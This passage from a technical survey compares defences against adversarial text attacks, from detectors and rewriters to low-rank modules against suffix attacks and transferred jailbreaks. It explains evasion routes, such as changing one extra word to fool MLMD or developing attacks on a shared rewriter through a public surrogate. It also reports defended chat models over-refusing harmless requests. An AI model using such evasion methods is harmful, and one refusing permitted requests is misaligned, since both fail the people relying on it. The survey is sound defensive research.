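Replacing random words in an attacked text can restore the correct label. In *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, Wang, Xiong and He (2021) attacked AG's News stories with TextFooler and replaced 40% of the words at random with an unknown-word symbol. The classifier then labelled about half of the attacked stories correctly and still got over 90% of the clean ones right. The attacker's words mislead the classifier in combination, so random replacement tends to break the attack before it removes too many words to identify the topic.

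Their detector, RS&V, uses synonyms instead of the unknown-word symbol, because synonyms do less harm to clean texts. It has five steps:

1. The program lists the most frequent words in the training texts, usually the top 2%, and never replaces them.
2. It makes 25 copies of the incoming text. In each copy, it picks 60% of the words (80% for long film reviews) and swaps each for a random synonym.
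3. The classifier labels the incoming text itself.
4. The classifier also scores every copy, and the program adds up the scores for each label. The label with the highest total is the voted label.
5. If the two labels agree, the program accepts the text. If they differ, it flags the text and returns the voted label.

Suppose that the classifier labels a review negative, and that five copies get these invented scores:

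| Copy | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Total | 6.7 | 3.8 |

Three of the five copies lean towards negative, but only slightly, and the total favours positive. RS&V therefore flags the review and returns "positive".

RS&V always returns the voted label, whether or not it flags the text. As a classifier, it therefore closely resembles SAFER, an earlier method that votes over random synonyms, and the flag is a by-product. RS&V runs the model 26 times per text, which would take about a quarter of a second with Yang and Liu's prefix-tuned GPT-2 medium.

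Wang and colleagues compared RS&V with FGWS, a 2021 detector by Mozes and colleagues that replaces rare words with their most frequent synonyms. FGWS relies on the tendency of attacks to use words that seldom occur in the training texts. The table gives accuracy for BERT, averaged over five word substitution attacks. (For RS&V on AG's News, the paper prints an average of 92.8%, but its five scores average 91.7%.)

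| Data set | Undefended, clean / attacked (%) | FGWS, clean / attacked | RS&V, clean / attacked | F1, FGWS / RS&V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 94.9 / 65.2 | 94.6 / 88.4 | 94.6 / 91.7 | 87.1 / 92.1 |
| IMDB | 91.9 / 14.6 | 92.5 / 82.0 | 92.1 / 88.7 | 91.8 / 96.5 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 76.7 / 15.5 | 75.7 / 63.8 | 75.8 / 69.5 | 88.8 / 93.0 |

A detector's F1 score combines recall, the share of attacked texts the detector flags, with precision, the share of its flags that are correct. F1 alone doesn't determine the false-positive rate, the share of clean texts flagged by mistake. If half the test texts were attacked, a detector with an F1 of 96.5% could have a false-positive rate anywhere from zero to about 7%. False alarms do fairly little harm in RS&V, because the program still returns a label and clean accuracy changed by less than a point.

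### Masking one word at a time

MLMD, from *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, replaces words more carefully. It hides each word in turn and asks RoBERTa for the three likeliest words to fill the gap. The classifier then labels all the completed texts. The score is the share of them that keep the original label:

S = (completed texts with the original label) / 3n,

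where n is the number of words. Clean texts mostly score close to 1, and MLMD flags any text whose score falls below a threshold.

A 20-word review requires 60 runs of the classifier and 20 of RoBERTa, and a 215-word film review requires 645 and 215. Much of the effect comes from hiding words, even without RoBERTa. When the researchers skipped RoBERTa and had the classifier label the texts with gaps, detection accuracy on AG's News dropped by only about 1 to 5 points. An operator could avoid storing a second model by accepting some loss of accuracy, if the classifier can label texts with gaps reliably.

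The researchers report accuracy and F1 but no false-positive rate. Their test sets contain equal numbers of clean and attacked texts, however, so the missing figure can be worked out. Let t be the share of attacked texts flagged and f the share of clean texts flagged. Then

accuracy = (t + 1 − f) / 2 and F1 = 2t / (1 + t + f),

which gives

t = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (1 − F1) and f = t + 1 − 2 × accuracy.

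For BERT on AG's News under TextBugger, accuracy and F1 are both 0.950, so MLMD flagged about 95% of attacked texts and 5% of clean ones. On SST-2 under TextFooler, the accuracy of 0.901 and F1 of 0.903 imply that it flagged about 92% of attacked texts and 12% of clean ones. These rates are rough because rounding can shift them by a point or two, and a few of the published pairs, such as an accuracy of 0.983 with an F1 of 0.985, are impossible for a balanced test set. Even so, the false-alarm rate on SST-2's film reviews is high.

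The researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on balanced data. An operator who expects few attacks would lower it, which would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through.

### A separate detector for each task

TextShield learns what attacked texts look like. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextShield*, used saliency, which measures how strongly each word affects the predicted label. In its simplest form, the saliency of word i for label j is a gradient,

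r = ∂F_j(X) / ∂w_i,

where F_j(X) is the classifier's confidence in the label for text X and w_i is the word's vector. Attackers concentrate on influential words, so an attacked text should have an unusual pattern of saliency. TextShield calculates saliency in four ways, passes each set of values to a small recurrent network, and combines the four verdicts.

Shen and colleagues trained TextShield's detector on 2,000 successful attacks per class and the same number of clean texts, leaving out the attack used for testing. For BERT, the detector flagged 90% to 98% of attacked texts, compared with 58% to 86% for FGWS in the results they quote. If the test sets had equal numbers of attacked and clean texts, TextShield's F1 and recall scores imply false-positive rates of roughly 3% to 11%.

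A corrector then replaces the most salient words in a flagged text with their most common synonyms. With BERT, this raised accuracy on texts attacked with PWWS from 40.7% to 88.6% on IMDB and from 68.0% to 90.0% on AG's News. Accuracy on clean texts fell by 0.6 points on AG's News and by 4 points on IMDB, a large loss that presumably occurs because the corrector damages clean reviews that the detector flags by mistake.

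In a modular deployment, TextShield's recurrent networks would take up little space, but each task would need its own because saliency depends on the classifier. The serving software would also have to compute gradients for every text, as it does in robust prefix-tuning.

Other detectors specialise in one kind of attack. DARCY (Le, Park and Lee, 2021) catches universal triggers with honeypots, which are weaknesses planted so that an attacker's search will find them and reveal the attack. This approach is appealing for prefixes, which triggers defeat so easily, but an operator would still need another defence against typos and synonyms.

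### A detector inside the classifier

RAPID, from Yang and Li (2023), in *The Best Defense is Attack*, trains the classifier to recognise attacks itself. The operator runs three attacks (PWWS, TextFooler and BAE) on every training text and keeps the results, including the failed attempts. The model then trains on three objectives at once:

L = L_class + L_detect + L_adv + λ‖θ‖²

L_class is the classification error on clean texts, L_detect is the error in telling clean texts from attacked ones, and L_adv is the classification error on attacked texts. A final term discourages large weights. The model classifies each text and checks whether it was attacked in a single pass, so detection adds almost no computation.

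The table gives the percentage of successful attacks that RAPID flagged with BERT. Yang and Li report a false-positive rate of about 2%. The training attacks did not include CLARE.

| Data set | PWWS | TextFooler | BAE | CLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 79.0 | 62.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 97.3 | 93.9 | 80.6 | 60.4 |
| AG's News | 90.1 | 90.3 | 57.6 | 62.8 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 87.3 | 87.5 | 82.5 | 64.9 |

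Detection rates for three other unfamiliar attacks ranged from 68% to 95%. CLARE and BAE both use a language model to choose words that suit the context, so they may leave fewer misused words to detect. This may explain the weak results against CLARE and, on AG's News, against BAE.

RAPID repairs flagged texts by attacking them again. It treats the predicted label as wrong and runs the PWWS attack until the label changes. It does this three times, compares the model's internal representations of the three results, and returns the label of the one most similar to the others. Yang and Li report that this corrects 92% to 99.99% of the attacked texts that the detector catches.

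The top of that range is weak evidence that the search finds the right label, because with two classes, reversing the answer on every successful attack would score 100% without any search. The results of 92% to 96% on Yahoo! Answers, which has ten classes, are better evidence.

The search is also slow. Classifying a clean SST-2 review took 0.006 seconds, and repairing a flagged one took nearly 0.6 seconds. For Amazon reviews, the times were 0.007 and about 4 seconds. If 2% of clean texts are flagged and repaired, the average time per clean text roughly triples on SST-2 and rises about thirteenfold on Amazon reviews. An attacker could tie up the service by sending many obviously altered texts, even if none fooled the classifier.

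Yang and Li also tested RS&V and found that it caught at most 40% of attacks on SST-2. But all twelve detection rates they give for RS&V also appear in another table as rates for a version of RAPID. At least one of the tables must be wrong, so their test is not a reason to reject RS&V.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Most published tests use equal numbers of clean and attacked texts, which makes detectors look far more precise than they would be in actual use. Suppose a classifier receives 100,000 texts a day, and a detector flags 94% of attacked texts and 2% of clean ones, as RAPID does on SST-2 under the PWWS attack.

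| Share of texts attacked | Attacks caught | Clean texts flagged | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,000 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 15% | 14,100 | 1,700 | 89% |
| 1% | 940 | 1,980 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 94 | 1,998 | 4.5% |

If one text in a thousand is an attack, the detector flags about 2,000 innocent users a day to catch 94 attackers. At MLMD's estimated false-positive rate of 12% on short reviews, it would flag about 12,000.

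What the system does with flagged texts determines how much harm this causes. In a two-class task, RAPID reverses the answer. This corrects an attacked text but spoils a clean one that the classifier had labelled correctly. If q is the share of successfully attacked texts, the reversals improve overall accuracy only when

q × 0.94 > (1 − q) × 0.02,

or when q is above about 2%. Below that level, the detector causes more errors than it prevents. It may still be worth having if attacks do far more damage than ordinary mistakes, as when a single fraudulent email gets through.

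The 2% figure may also be optimistic for ordinary users. Yang and Li attribute RAPID's success with unfamiliar attacks to its sensitivity to grammatical errors and misused words. People make the same errors when they type on a phone or write in a second language, so such a detector would probably flag some groups of users much more often than others. News stories and published film reviews contain few of these errors, so an operator should measure false positives on messages from the service's own users.

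### When the attacker can query the detector

In most of these tests, the detector received texts that had fooled the undefended classifier. This probably explains why TextShield, on IMDB with BERT, correctly classified 90.5% of texts from a genetic algorithm attack but only 88.3% of clean texts.

Wang and colleagues let the attacker query the classifier and detector together. They used AG's News and a word-level CNN, an older kind of network. One of the five attacks, HLA, uses only the final label.

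| Attack | FGWS, attacker unaware (%) | FGWS, attacker has access | RS&V, attacker unaware | RS&V, attacker has access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 76.2 | 48.3 | 84.1 | 83.3 |
| PWWS | 75.8 | 45.4 | 85.1 | 81.4 |
| PSO | 76.2 | 42.7 | 86.8 | 84.8 |
| TextFooler | 77.5 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 85.0 |
| HLA | 80.0 | 50.9 | 88.1 | 89.4 |

FGWS lost between 27 and 34 points, which left it only 5 to 9 points above the undefended classifier against four of the attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacker avoided rare words, which are the only ones FGWS replaces.

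RS&V lost less than 4 points, which they credit to its randomness making it hard for an attacker to find promising edits. This is weaker protection than if no damaging edits existed. An attacker could remove much of the noise by averaging over repeated queries, but the experiment doesn't include such an attacker. Under HLA, accuracy was higher when the attacker had access than when they didn't, which suggests that noise was interfering with the search.

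Results for SAFER, which also uses random synonyms, are another reason for doubt. On AG's News under TextFooler, it lost most of its apparent robustness when Zeng and colleagues averaged its scores instead of counting votes. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) found SAFER no better than no defence against the same attack. RS&V adds up scores in much the same way, yet it kept 85%. The classifiers and substitution settings differed, so the results may not conflict, but someone should repeat the RS&V test on a pretrained language model with an attacker who averages.

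The MLMD paper does not test an attack on the detector, but argues that evading it would require text that resembles normal language, which conflicts with fooling the classifier. There seems to be a simpler way to evade MLMD, which is to change one more word than necessary, because MLMD hides only one word at a time. Suppose an attacker changes three words in a 20-word review and needs all three changes to flip the label. With three refills per word, if refilling any changed word restores the right label, 9 of the 60 completed texts disagree with the original prediction, and the score drops to 0.85. If the attacker then changes a fourth word so that any three changes are enough, no single refill can restore the label, and the score returns to 1, like that of a clean text.

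Standard attacks don't take this precaution, because they stop at the first edit that flips the label. According to the MLMD paper, TextFooler's texts are easy to detect because they lie close to the decision boundary. Shen and colleagues also found TextFooler the easiest of four attacks to detect, although they consider it much stronger than two of the others. These detectors may therefore owe much of their success to attacks that stop early. Detection has a discouraging history in image classification, where Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors in a 2017 paper.

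### Training a model to undo attacks

Gupta and colleagues built ATINTER, a rewriter that doesn't need to be told whether a text has been attacked. They trained T5, a Google language model that takes text as input and generates text as output, to turn attacked texts back into the originals and to copy clean texts unchanged.

The training pairs come from running TextFooler on a task's training set. An attack usually makes several edits, and each one lowers the classifier's confidence in the right label. ATINTER therefore trains on every intermediate version as well as the last. Suppose that TextFooler changes "The child is at the beach" one word at a time. The pairs would be:

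| Input | Target |
|---|---|
| The child is at the beach. | The child is at the beach. |
| The youngster is at the beach. | The child is at the beach. |
| The youngster is at the shore. | The child is at the beach. |

The example also shows a limit of the method. "The youngster is at the shore" is a good sentence, and nothing in it reveals that the original said "child". The rewriter can only learn which words attacks tend to introduce and which words they usually replace.

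The classifier in the main experiments was BERT-base. MR is a second collection of film reviews. Gupta and colleagues trained a separate rewriter for each data set. Each cell gives the figure without ATINTER and then with it. The attack columns show the percentage of attacks that failed. This percentage can be slightly higher than accuracy under attack if it leaves out texts the classifier already got wrong.

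| Data set | Clean accuracy (%) | TextFooler | TextBugger | BAE | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4 / 92.0 | 4.8 / 24.0 | 31.3 / 40.5 | 33.9 / 34.2 | 13.4 / 22.9 | 18.6 / 25.3 |
| MR | 84.2 / 84.3 | 10.7 / 21.1 | 37.3 / 45.7 | 38.4 / 38.6 | 18.7 / 26.4 | 22.3 / 32.5 |
| MNLI | 83.5 / 83.0 | 1.1 / 16.1 | 4.2 / 9.7 | 19.3 / 20.4 | 2.4 / 10.9 | 4.2 / 9.5 |
| AG's News | 94.9 / 94.7 | 18.2 / 73.0 | 47.7 / 63.9 | 84.8 / 87.3 | 43.2 / 63.9 | 38.9 / 49.7 |

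ATINTER improved every result under attack, including those for DeepWordBug, which makes typos that the rewriter never saw in training, but it barely helped against BAE. On SST-2, it lowered clean accuracy by about 0.5 points and stopped 24.0% of TextFooler attacks. ADFAR, the best earlier defence in the comparison, combines a detector with random substitution. It lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and stopped 19.5% of TextFooler attacks.

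These numbers are worse than the detectors' 80% and 90% scores, but the test was harder. The attacks could make unlimited queries, and they evidently queried the rewriter and classifier together, since TextFooler needed an average of 137 queries per SST-2 review with ATINTER and 95 without it. ATINTER made the classifier harder to fool, but TextFooler still succeeded three times out of four on SST-2.

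A larger rewriter does better. The table gives the average over the five attacks on SST-2, where the undefended classifier stops 20.4%.

| Rewriter | Parameters | Clean accuracy (%) | Attacks stopped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 60 million | 92.4 | 21.9 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 92.0 | 29.4 |
| T5-large | 770 million | 92.4 | 37.8 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 92.1 | 45.9 |

The smallest rewriter is hardly worth running. With the largest, more than twice as many attacks fail as with no defence. The gains from size show no clear sign of levelling off, so a modern language model might well do better, but it would be many times larger than the 110-million-parameter classifier it protects.

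### One rewriter in front of many tasks

ATINTER's input and output are both ordinary text, so it doesn't depend on the classifier's weights, activations or labels. This is useful in a modular deployment because the operator can keep the same rewriter when retraining a module or replacing the base model.

Gupta and colleagues put the rewriter they had trained for BERT on SST-2 in front of other classifiers for the same task. The share of TextFooler attacks that failed rose from 5.0% to 25.1% for RoBERTa, from 2.9% to 17.8% for DistilBERT and from 4.2% to 19.0% for ALBERT. Accuracy on unattacked inputs fell by less than one percentage point for all three.

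They also tried the same rewriter on other tasks, again under TextFooler.

| Task | No rewriter (%) | Rewriter trained on SST-2 | Rewriter trained on the task itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews) | 10.7 | 29.3 | 21.1 |
| AG's News (topics) | 18.2 | 30.8 | 73.0 |
| MNLI (inference) | 1.1 | 2.8 | 16.1 |

On MR, the borrowed rewriter beat the one trained for the task, probably because SST-2 has about six times as many training texts. The transfer from film reviews to news is more surprising, since the two tasks share neither subject nor labels. But the gain of nearly 13 points is less than a quarter of the gain from a rewriter trained on news, and the borrowed rewriter lowers clean accuracy by at least a point. On MNLI, it was almost useless.

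The obvious next step is to train one rewriter on texts from every task, which Gupta and colleagues leave to future work. They did find that a rewriter can learn to counter some attacks without any task data. They took 100,000 sentences from Wikipedia, replaced 15% of the words with near neighbours and trained T5 to restore the originals. This training alone raised the share of failed TextFooler attacks on SST-2 from 4.8% to 9.6%. Adding it before the usual training raised the share from 24.0% to 26.5%.

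A T5-base rewriter takes about 840 MB at 4 bytes per parameter. In a deployment of a hundred tasks, sharing one copy adds 8.4 MB per task and raises the total from 915 MB to about 1.8 GB. A separate rewriter for each task would take 84 GB, as much as about 60 full copies of GPT-2 medium at the same precision. The storage argument for rewriting therefore depends on tasks sharing a rewriter, but the evidence is weakest for shared rewriters.

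When a new kind of attack appears, the operator retrains one rewriter, whereas adversarial data augmentation would require retraining a hundred modules. A new task can also use the existing rewriter immediately.

ATINTER adds considerable time per text. Gupta and colleagues measured 95 milliseconds per text with ATINTER and 22 with SHIELD, a defence that retrains the end of the classifier and adds no second model. T5 generates its output one token at a time, so a long email would take much longer than a one-line review.

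A detector in front of the rewriter could remove most of that delay. If the system rewrote only flagged texts, a false-positive rate of 2% would add about 1.5 milliseconds to the average processing time for clean texts. False alarms would also do little harm, because the rewriter usually leaves clean texts as they are. Rewriting flagged texts seems a better use of a detector than refusing them or reversing their labels, although any attack the detector missed would reach the classifier unaltered.

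Sharing a rewriter also creates a single point of failure. If it goes down, every task loses its protection or stops working. If it mishandles a certain kind of text, such as product names or slang, every task receives the damaged version. An attacker who learns which edits survive rewriting can use them against all hundred tasks, whereas a weakness in one prefix may affect only one task.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that someone could attack the rewriter but did not test this. They expect it to be difficult, because the attacker can't see the rewriter's output scores and small edits tend to cause larger changes in the rewritten text. But the attacker can work with the classifier's scores alone, as the attacks in their experiments did. An attacker could also train a similar rewriter from the public T5 weights and use it to develop attacks.

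### Storing a detector or rewriter as a task module

Most of the storage in these designs comes from adding a second full model. An operator could avoid this by training the detector as another small module on the shared base model. At the size of Yang and Liu's prefixes, one detector for the whole deployment would take 1.9 MB. Each text would go through the base model twice, once with the detection module and once with its task module, which would roughly double the processing time of 10 milliseconds per review.

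RAPID's design could avoid the second pass, because an output layer that separates clean from attacked texts could read the activations that the task module already produces. For GPT-2 medium, this layer needs only 2,050 numbers, or about 8 KB. But the module would have to learn classification and detection together. Yang and Li trained all of BERT's weights to do both. When they removed the objective that teaches the model to classify attacked texts, detection rates fell by up to about 20 points. In Yang and Liu's experiments, prefixes were poor at learning to classify attacked texts, so a detector built on a prefix might be much weaker than RAPID.

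If the base model can generate text, the rewriter could also be a module. It would occupy a few megabytes instead of 840, so the operator could store a separate one for each task and avoid the weak transfer from film reviews to news. However, ATINTER's results depended heavily on the size of the rewriter, and its developers trained all of T5's weights. It is unclear whether a small module could learn the same corrections, but testing this would be easy because the attacked texts used to train ATINTER could also train the module.

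## Low-rank defence modules for large language models

An operator could also train a small module solely to make the classifier harder to fool. The case for this gets stronger as the base model grows. A full copy of GPT-2 medium takes 725 MB, while Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open model with 8 billion parameters, takes about 15 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. A defence that stored a full set of changed weights for each of a hundred tasks would therefore need about 1.5 TB. Training a larger model also takes more compute, because a search for damaging edits runs the whole model many times.

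He and colleagues (2026), cited earlier for latent adversarial training, tried to reduce both costs. They built classifiers on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Pythia-1.4B to judge the sentiment of IMDB reviews. They also built Pythia classifiers to detect spam in Enron emails and to perform an artificial password-checking task. Their attacker leaves the original text unchanged and appends ten tokens chosen for it. The end of the text is a good place to attack because the classifier computes its answer from the activation at the last position. The GCG attack uses gradients to choose the tokens, and the RandomToken attack tries random ones.

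### Perturbing activations instead of tokens

Searching over tokens is slow. In each round, GCG calculates a gradient, runs the model on 128 candidate texts and then changes a single token. The search took up over 97% of the computation in R2D2, a method that trains on texts found this way.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches among activations instead:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ L(x, y; θ) + λ · max over H̃ near H(x) of L(H̃, y; θ) ]

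Here H(x) is the activations that text x produces at one layer, H̃ is a perturbed version within a fixed distance of H(x), θ is the model's weights, and λ controls how much the perturbed version counts. Embedding-level adversarial training perturbs the network's input embeddings instead. He and colleagues' version of LAT perturbs the last 20 positions, takes eight gradient steps to raise the error, and then updates all the weights.

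LAT needs less computation because a gradient step adjusts thousands of numbers at once, so eight steps replace hundreds of trials with candidate tokens. The backward pass can also stop at the perturbed layer instead of continuing to the input. With Llama, LAT took 167 trillion arithmetic operations per 512-token training example, while R2D2 took 3,750 trillion. The eight search steps still account for about two thirds of LAT's computation.

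### Editing activations with ReFT

Ordinary LAT produces a new full copy of the model. He and colleagues froze the classifier and trained only a ReFT module (short for representation fine-tuning). LoRA changes weight matrices, usually in every layer, and so affects every position in the text. ReFT changes no weights. It edits the activations themselves, at one layer and at chosen positions:

Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

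The r rows of R are directions at right angles to one another, so Rh gives the activation's coordinates along them. ReFT replaces these coordinates with Wh + b and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

ReFT can repair damage only along the directions it edits. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and an attack moves it from (3, 2), its value on the clean text, to (3, 4). A module with R = (0, 1), W = (0.5, 0) and b = 0.5 replaces the second number with one calculated from the first, 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2, which restores (3, 2). If the attack instead moves the activation to (5, 2), the module leaves the first number unchanged and changes the second to 3, which makes the error slightly worse.

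For Llama, r is 64 and each activation has 4,096 numbers, so the module has 2 × 64 × 4,096 + 64 = 524,352 parameters and takes 2 MB at 4 bytes each. It is almost the same size as Yang and Liu's prefix, although Llama is more than twenty times as large as their base model. Operators can't fold the module into the weights, as they could with LoRA, because the module applies only at some positions. But the edit adds only about 0.01% to the computation at each position.

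Editing only the last position doesn't work well, even though the classifier reads its answer there. In the next layer, attention lets the last position collect information from its neighbours, which the appended tokens still disturb. With Pythia on IMDB, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the module edited one position and 26% when it edited twenty. Edits in layers near the end of the network failed, probably because the disturbance had already spread through most of the layers.

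### Cheaper training attacks from a pruned model

The module's training still needs a search through a model with billions of parameters. He and colleagues run that search on a surrogate, a slimmed-down copy of the classifier. They remove neurons from the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every position separately, which hold about two thirds of the parameters. A neuron's score is

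Σ |a · ∂L/∂a|,

where a is its output and the sum runs over a small set of clean training texts. The product estimates how much the error would change if the neuron's output dropped to zero. The program removes the quarter of neurons with the lowest scores.

Each training step then has three parts:

1. The program takes eight gradient steps on the surrogate to find a damaging perturbation.
2. It applies this perturbation to the full classifier, with the ReFT module attached, and computes the error.
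3. It updates the module to reduce this error and the error on the clean text.

This works only if perturbations found on the surrogate also damage the full classifier, because otherwise the module trains against harmless changes. On IMDB with Pythia, GCG succeeded against 26% of texts when the training perturbations were found on the full model, 33% when they were found on a surrogate missing a quarter of its neurons, and 89% when the surrogate was missing half. When the quarter was removed at random, GCG succeeded against 95%, compared with 97% without a defence.

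On the spam task, pruning a quarter of the neurons lowered the attack's success rate from 26% to 8%. He and colleagues suggest that pruning removed neurons irrelevant to the task and gave the search a cleaner direction. The best amount of pruning evidently depends on the task, so an operator with many tasks would have to find it for each one.

### Robustness and computation

Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy on IMDB, then the success rates of the RandomToken and GCG attacks, all in percent. CAT perturbs embeddings and trains a LoRA module.

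| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98 / 93 / 97 | 100 / 98 / 99 | 97 / 73 / 97 |
| R2D2, all weights | 100 / 8 / 58 | 96 / 7 / 35 | 100 / 5 / 19 |
| LAT, all weights | 95 / 0 / 2 | 95 / 6 / 10 | 96 / 1 / 14 |
| CAT, LoRA module | 98 / 1 / 8 | 97 / 3 / 35 | 98 / 4 / 19 |
| LAT, ReFT module and surrogate | 98 / 5 / 15 | 98 / 38 / 26 | 94 / 14 / 33 |

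With Llama, a 2 MB ReFT module removed most of the vulnerability to both attacks. LAT on all the weights did better, and so did CAT, whose LoRA module has about 42 million parameters, 80 times as many as the ReFT module. Each success rate comes from attacks on 100 texts, so a difference as small as that between 8% and 15% could be due to chance.

These attacks ran against the defended classifier, with gradients passing through the ReFT module, so the results are more convincing than tests on saved texts. But the Qwen result suggests that GCG was too weak. GCG used gradients and tested up to 1,280 candidates per text, yet it succeeded less often than RandomToken, which tried at most 500 random suffixes. He and colleagues suggest that the random suffixes exploited a bias in the classifier towards one label. An attacker can use whichever method works, so the defended Qwen classifier fails on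 at least 38% of texts, and a longer search would probably raise that figure. He and colleagues acknowledge that the defence still needs testing against attackers who have more computation or know which positions it edits.

The other tasks gave mixed results. On spam with Pythia, GCG succeeded 8% of the time against the ReFT module, 11% against R2D2 and 29% against LAT on all the weights. On the password task, the rates were 52%, 4% and 88% respectively. The password texts are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so ten extra tokens change them a lot. Training on real token attacks worked far better there than training on smooth perturbations.

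The module's effect also depends on where the attacker puts the tokens. Tokens at the start of an IMDB review fooled the undefended Pythia classifier 26% of the time and the defended one 24% of the time. Universal triggers go at the start, so this module may do little against them.

The ReFT method used 29.6% fewer operations than LAT on average, with savings of 41% for Qwen, 31% for Pythia and only 16% for Llama. The Llama saving may be too low. The cost formula from He and colleagues gives about 120 trillion operations per example for Llama when a quarter of the surrogate's neurons are pruned, and about 140 trillion when none are. They report 139.8 trillion, so either that count leaves out the saving from pruning or the Llama run did not use a pruned surrogate. At 120 trillion, the average saving would be about a third.

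Memory savings were larger. Peak memory fell from 56.4 to 14.8 GB for Qwen and from 25.4 to 11.0 GB for Pythia. CAT trains under 1% of the parameters but still needed 51.2 and 25.3 GB respectively, so a small module doesn't guarantee low training memory.

### How large a defence module has to be

A ReFT module gives little protection unless its rank is high enough. He et al. varied the rank r of the ReFT module for Llama on IMDB and measured the success rate of the GCG attack, which was 97% without a defence.

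| Rank | Share of the model's parameters (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | GCG success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0004 | 98 | 94 |
| 16 | 0.0017 | 97 | 87 |
| 32 | 0.0033 | 98 | 56 |
| 64 | 0.0066 | 98 | 15 |

Clean accuracy was 97% or 98% at every rank, so an operator who chose the smallest module based on clean accuracy alone would pick rank 4 and get almost no protection. Protection improved most steeply at the last step, which suggests that a rank above 64 might help further. These results also fit Yang and Liu's finding that a prefix learned less from adversarial training than the full model did.

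Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (*AnchorRep*, 2026) found a less regular relation between size and protection. Their LoRA module protects chat models against jailbreaks that an attacker prepared on a different open model. They argue that such attacks can transfer because models arrange harmful requests in similar ways internally. They measure this similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how similar each pair of prompts is inside one model with how similar the same pair is inside another.

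Training lowers this similarity between the defended model and a frozen second model, the anchor. Other terms in the loss train the defended model to refuse harmful requests and to keep its answers to harmless ones close to the originals. Training uses 30 harmful requests and no attacks, and takes 15 to 30 minutes on one GPU.

On Mistral-7B, the module cut the success rate of transferred attacks from 36% to about 1%. The other four models tested were already below 3% without a defence, so most of the evidence comes from Mistral. When Wertheizer and colleagues ran GCG directly on the defended Mistral, it succeeded 40% of the time, down from 76% without the defence. Their main table gives 2% for attacks labelled as optimised on the defended model. Those attacks most likely came from the undefended version, which would make this another case of saved attacks overstating robustness.

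They then restricted the module to some of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers. The attack column gives success rates for attacks prepared on Llama-3, on the anchor and on other models. The last column gives the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests in the OR-Bench Hard test that the model refused.

| Layers with LoRA | Rank | Size (% of the standard module) | Attack success (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
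|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | – | – | 4 / 4 / 2 | 66.1 |
| All 32 | 32 | 100 | 1 / 0 / 2 | 58.3 |
| 16 to 31 | 32 | 50 | 21 / 23 / 12 | 5.4 |
| 0 to 15 | 32 | 50 | 31 / 26 / 31 | 13.5 |
| 12 to 20 | 32 | 28 | 31 / 38 / 44 | 2.9 |
| 14 to 18 | 32 | 16 | 20 / 22 / 12 | 5.7 |
| 16 only | 32 | 3 | 18 / 19 / 18 | 30.2 |
| 12 to 19 | 128 | 100 | 0.3 overall | 5.4 |

(For the module on all layers, the text of the paper gives 38.5% refusals where its table gives 58.3%.)

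Every restricted module at rank 32 made Llama-3 easier to attack than it was with no defence. These modules also made it refuse far fewer harmless requests, so they may have weakened its general tendency to refuse. Raising the rank to 128 on eight middle layers, which gives as many parameters as the standard module, restored the protection and kept refusals of harmless requests low.

Wertheizer and colleagues conclude that the restricted modules failed because they had too few parameters. The last row supports this, but the rows above it don't show a steady trend. A module on one layer, with 3% of the parameters, did about as well as one on half the network. The comparison doesn't include a low-rank module spread over all the layers, which would help separate the effect of size from the effect of placement.

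### Refusals of harmless requests

When a chat model refuses a harmless request, it makes the same kind of error as a detector that raises a false alarm. With the standard module, the refusal rate on OR-Bench Hard rose by 4 to 6 points for Mistral, Vicuna and Qwen, and fell by 1 point for Phi-3 and nearly 8 for Llama-3. On a second test, FalseReject, Vicuna's refusal rate rose more, from 23.6% to 36.4%.

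These modest changes depend on careful tuning. For Mistral, refusals rose by 4 points when the CKA term had a weight of 0.7 and by 76 points when the weight was lowered to 0.18. The success rate of transferred attacks was near zero in both cases, so an operator who judged the module by attack success alone could easily choose a version that refuses almost everything. Only this weight needs much adjustment between models.

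Refusal rates can also hide damage. Wertheizer and colleagues retrained an earlier defence, Circuit Breakers, on Llama-3 and found that refusals of harmless requests fell by 49 points. But 77% of the retrained model's answers to harmless requests were gibberish, which doesn't count as a refusal.

### Adding a defence module to a task module

He and colleagues fine-tuned all of each classifier's weights for the task before they trained the ReFT module, so their 2 MB defence for Llama requires a separate 15 GB copy of the model for each task. To keep one shared base model, an operator would also have to train a small module for the task and combine it with the defence. He and colleagues don't test this combination, and Wertheizer and colleagues' main results are for general chat models without a separate task module.

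The two modules could interfere with each other. Suppose that a task's LoRA module changes the activation at the edited layer from h to h + δ. After a ReFT edit, that change becomes

δ − RᵀRδ + RᵀWδ.

The edit replaces the part of δ that lies along the edit's own directions. For Llama, these are only 64 of 4,096 directions, but training selected them for their effect on the label, so the task module may well depend on the same ones.

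Two LoRA modules are easier to attach together, because the model can add their corrections:

h = W₀x + w₁ΔW₁x + w₂ΔW₂x,

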